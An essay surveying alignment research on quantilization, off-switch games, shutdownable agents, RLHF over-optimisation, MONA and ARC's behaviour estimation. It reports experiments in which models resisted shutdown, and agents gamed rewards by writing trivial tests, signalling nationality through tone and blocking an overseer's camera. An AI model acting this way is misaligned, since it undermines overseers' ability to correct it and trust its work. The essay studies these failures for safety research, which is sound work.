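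Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, from 2015, keeps the utility function but weakens the optimisation. It starts from a baseline distribution over actions that people already trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely they are. A 1% quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top 1%. MIRI gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market but whose utility function leaves out market crashes. A maximiser might cause a crash, while a quantilizer would mostly do what a very good trader does.

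The safety guarantee follows from the definition. No action is more than 100 times as likely as under the baseline, so the expected harm is at most 100 times the baseline's, even if nobody can say in advance what the harms are. If a human trader has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing the market, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

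However, the guarantee covers only a single choice. If a disaster requires ten unusual actions in a row, a quantilizer that chooses each one separately could make the whole sequence up to 100^10 times as likely. *Embedded Agency* compares the method to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and leaves open where a trustworthy set of actions to sample from would come from.

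Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization in three computer games with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop without falling, but its reward measured how far it leaned forward. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to lean forward and fall over. The quantilizers, which imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, beat the reinforcement learners in all three games. Imitating all the demonstrations worked somewhat better than quantilizing in two of the games, but in the hopping game a quantilizer that imitated the top 1% did clearly better.

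Carey also found that the guarantee requires a limit on how far the measured reward can understate an action's true value, but not on how far it can overstate it. Without a limit on understatement, huge unmeasured benefits could offset huge unmeasured harms in the baseline's average, and the quantilizer might keep the harmful actions without the beneficial ones.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that weaker optimisation is an inefficient safety measure because it restricts useful planning as much as harmful planning.

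### A reason to accept the off-switch

Suppose a robot is considering an action that would be worth 10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. The robot can also propose the action and wait. If the owner knows whether the action is good for her, she will allow it in the good case and switch the robot off in the bad one. Waiting is then worth 6 on average, so the robot gains 4 over acting at once by leaving its off-switch alone.

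*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants only what is best for its owner but is unsure what that is. The paper proves that if the owner always chooses correctly, the robot never gains by disabling its off switch, and it does better by waiting for the owner's decision whenever its planned action might be either good or bad.

The result depends on the owner's judgement, because the robot in this example defers only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so the robot defers only if e is below 0.05.

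More generally, suppose the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

σ² × s − |μ| × c

where c is the probability that the owner will overrule the robot's best guess. The number s measures how steeply her chance of allowing the action rises with its value, averaged over the robot's beliefs. Deference fails when this expression is negative, as it will be for a confident robot with an erratic owner. Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

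Making the robot extremely unsure doesn't solve the problem. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and exaggerating that uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has many actions to choose from. A robot with another source of information might also disable the switch, find out whether the action is good, and then decide for itself.

Even a perfectly rational owner may not be enough if she and the AI know different things. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an AI has some code for deleting files. Only the owner knows whether her computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs:

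| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the owner's best policy is to refuse on version 1 and agree on version 2, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The owner and the AI average (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. If the AI could tell the owner which code it had, she could make every decision herself, and they would average (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human somewhat more information, or the AI somewhat less, can make the AI defer less often.

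All these results are theorems and calculations about a single decision. They show what deference depends on but don't provide a way to train an AI that wants only what its owner wants.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wanted a safeguard that would work even if an agent had learned bad goals. Several theorems show that agents will often have an incentive to prevent or cause their own shutdown, but they all assume that the agent has complete preferences. Thornley therefore proposed an agent with incomplete preferences. It would have preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths of time.

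Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, turned this into a training method and tested it on simple agents. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then applied it to neural networks. Their agents move around a small grid collecting coins until a fixed time, and can press a button to get more time. An agent plays the same grid repeatedly but can't remember its earlier plays. In the ith play, its reward for a coin of value c is

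λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where k is the number of possible lengths, a is the number of earlier plays that had the same length as this one, and m is the most the agent could collect in that time. The constant λ is 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the longer one in eight of its first ten plays. In the eleventh, the formula multiplies its reward by 0.9³ = 0.73 if it chooses the longer one again and by 0.9⁻³ = 1.37 if it chooses the shorter. Because it can't remember whose turn it is, its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as much as it can in that time. Thornley and colleagues proved that every optimal policy does this.

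In new grids, the networks collected about 74% of what was available in the time they chose. Networks with ordinary training collected 67% or 64%, depending on the algorithm, and always chose the same length of time in a given grid.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* also covers two open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. After training on written choices between shorter and longer tasks, both chose each length about half the time. The researchers then gave them a kind of question they had not seen in training. In one example, a model drafting a mayor's speech has a 60% chance of being shut down early, with a draft that scores 4, and a 40% chance of being shut down later, with a draft that scores 9. It can raise the chance of the later shutdown to 70% by giving up one point in either case. This increases its expected score from 6 to 6.5, so an agent that maximises expected score would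 do it. An agent with no preference about timing would refuse, because its draft would score lower whenever the shutdown came.

Training reduced the models' average probability of paying to influence their shutdown from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. But Llama also became reluctant to influence its shutdown when this would have improved its score at both times, so it had learned too broad a rule. The tests were multiple-choice questions about imaginary tasks, which are very different from a situation where an agent has access to its own off-switch.

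In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that such training makes agents perform much worse. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. An agent with no preference between the two runs averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent collects 100. The first agent still gets a perfect score for usefulness, because the measure compares it only with what it could have collected in a run of the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't what people normally mean by usefulness. Thornley has argued that such agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, but the team has not yet tested this.

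Thorstad also doubts that the safeguard is necessary, because an agent that cares about people's wishes will treat an urgent request to stop as evidence that continuing would do harm, like the robot in the off-switch game. He discusses an experiment in which three of thirteen models usually kept working on maths problems after a warning that they were about to shut down. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% or less in two of them, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models always complied once the instructions made clear exactly how to do so, which suggests that some of the resistance came from confusion. But Thornley designed his method for agents with bad goals, and clearer instructions would not necessarily stop such agents.

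### Training from human feedback

Developers of large models rely mainly on human feedback to align them. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a reward model r to their choices, using the formula for noisy choice:

P(x preferred to y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The developers choose r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then train the language model to maximise

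average reward − β × KL divergence from the original model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) explains that the penalty is there to stop the model from drifting into gibberish that happens to score well.

The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model gives a curt answer 90% of the time and a helpful one 10% of the time, and the helpful answer scores one point more. The trained model gives the helpful answer 45% of the time with β = 0.5 and 94% of the time with β = 0.2.

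Reinforcement learning from human feedback combines rational-agent models with statistical learning. The reward model is a utility function, and training raises its expected value, in line with decision theory. But developers estimate this function from a sample of choices, so it has the weaknesses of any estimate learned from a sample. Smart and colleagues trace the method to the theory of revealed preference, which economists use to infer what people want from what they choose. A newer variant, direct preference optimisation, has no separate reward model but still learns from preference data.

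### What happens when optimisation goes too far

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, summarises work by Gao and colleagues on over-optimisation. They found that as training optimised a learned reward more strongly, answer quality, measured by a more trusted standard, rose and then fell.

*(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) describes an extreme case. A language model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example by making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 6. Without the penalty, its performance soon dropped to zero while many wrong answers earned high rewards. One answer to this puzzle came to 22 and still scored 3.3. The highest-scoring published example includes the line "7-7=1", and the program that checked answers also accepted it.

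*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of reward hacking in how training changes a model's weights. The directions of these changes shifted much more in runs where the model learned to exploit its reward than in clean runs. When the researchers allowed only changes that fitted the pattern of a clean run, the model took longer to find shortcuts on mathematical problems and kept more of its ability. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) proposes blending several models and using a small number of trusted rewards to decide how much each contributes.

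Best-of-N selection, another common technique, leaves the model unchanged. The model writes N answers, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. An answer can be picked only if it is among the N, so selection makes no answer more than N times as likely as it would be in a single sample. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit on expected harm as a 1% quantilizer.

Even within that limit, a search through many answers will find unusual ones, on which reward models are least reliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes lowering the scores of such answers. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the same problem in models that control robots. The more actions the system compared, the more it favoured those whose scores were too high. The researchers then had it choose at random among 75 candidates, with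 higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, which is close to quantilizing. With suitable settings, this raised the share of tasks completed safely by eight or nine percentage points from the 43.8% achieved without any selection. When the choice was too random, most of this gain disappeared.

### Rewarding one step at a time

An agent that acts over many steps can use early steps to corrupt the evaluation of later ones. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to remove the incentive to do this, and analyses it with a causal influence diagram, which has a node for each decision, event and reward, and arrows showing what influences what. Everitt and colleagues had used such diagrams to define a control incentive, which an agent has when it could get more reward by controlling some event directly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits each action with all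 the rewards that follow, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, including any camera or test that affects its score.

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) is a training method that scores each action using only that step's reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the agent's incentive to control later states and rewards. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current step.

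They tested the method in three settings, the first two with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash:

- **Programming.** The model wrote tests, then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA it earned less reward in training but wrote better code.
- **Loans.** The model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then made decisions based on the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality was a perfect guide to the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through its tone. For instance, it described the same finances less favourably when the applicant was English instead of Welsh. With MONA it did about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.
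- **Camera.** An agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. It could earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two. According to Heath, who checked the published results for a neural network, the agent did this 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never with MONA.

The overseer has to judge plans by how they look in advance. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after another model completed the task, the loan model went back to signalling nationality.

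This means MONA can't teach good strategies that no overseer understands. For example, top players thought AlphaGo's 37th move against the champion Lee Sedol was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering the user. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, because the risks were still too small to justify the possible loss of performance.

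Heath replaced perfect approval with a learned judge, as a practical system would need to. The best version never blocked the camera, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, whereas the original experiments took about a million, so too little training may partly explain the low figure.

### Estimating behaviour without sampling

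None of these methods can establish how often a finished model will fail, and neither can tests if the model can tell it is being tested. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, hopes to calculate the probability of a catastrophe from a network's weights, without having to observe one.

The average output of a single neuron is easy to calculate. If a neuron passes on positive inputs and otherwise outputs zero, and its inputs follow a standard bell curve, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this by sampling, with a typical error of 0.001, would take about 340,000 random inputs. ARC has an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, that calculates the mean, spread and finer statistics of each layer's signals from those of the layer before. On average over random settings of the weights, it estimates the network's average output more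 efficiently than sampling does.

ARC's rule is never to assume that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Suppose 520 of 1,000 random numbers below 2^30 (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. A pollster would estimate the overall share at 52%. An estimator that follows ARC's rule starts at 50%, since there is no obvious reason for either kind to be more common. It uses the 1,000 results only as information about those numbers, so its estimate rises by about 0.000002 of a percentage point. This is a sensible way to treat a model that could behave differently outside its tests.

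ARC's work lies between the two traditions. Like logical induction, it assigns probabilities to the results of calculations nobody has carried out, but it deals with neural networks. So far it has succeeded only in simple settings. Training produces weights that are far from random, so ARC would have to find the structure in them and use it to correct its estimates. ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this. It expects to have to watch the structure form during training, because cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a finished program so thoroughly that nobody could analyse it. ARC has also done little work on defining the good behaviour it would train a model towards.

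### Models of human error

The formula for noisy choice is the most widely used idea about human error, and it is part of every reward model of the kind described above. The penalised objective has the same form as a theory of bounded rationality in which a person weighs the utility of a better choice against the effort of thinking about it.

More detailed models of limited planning have had less influence. Neither Jacob and colleagues nor Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues used theirs to train a chatbot. Such models could plausibly be useful, since raters may prefer the worse of two long proofs because they have no time to check either. A reward model that allowed for this could give less weight to hurried judgements on hard questions.

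### Dewey's challenge after nine years

None of the designs above came from a complete description of good reasoning such as AIXI. The only method in general use takes little from decision theory beyond the idea of representing what people want with a single number, and engineers discovered the method's main weakness, over-optimisation, by experiment.

Theories of one aspect of an agent have done better. Thornley's work is the clearest example. His theorems about shutdown led him to drop the assumption of complete preferences, and this led to a training method that changed the answers of two real language models. The incentive diagram for MONA explains why that method works, although people could have thought of the method without it. Both methods are still experimental. The progress since 2017 has therefore been the kind one would expect from Soares's precedents, such as Shannon's work.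 Dewey's preferred approach, learning from what people demonstrate or approve, is close to human feedback and MONA.
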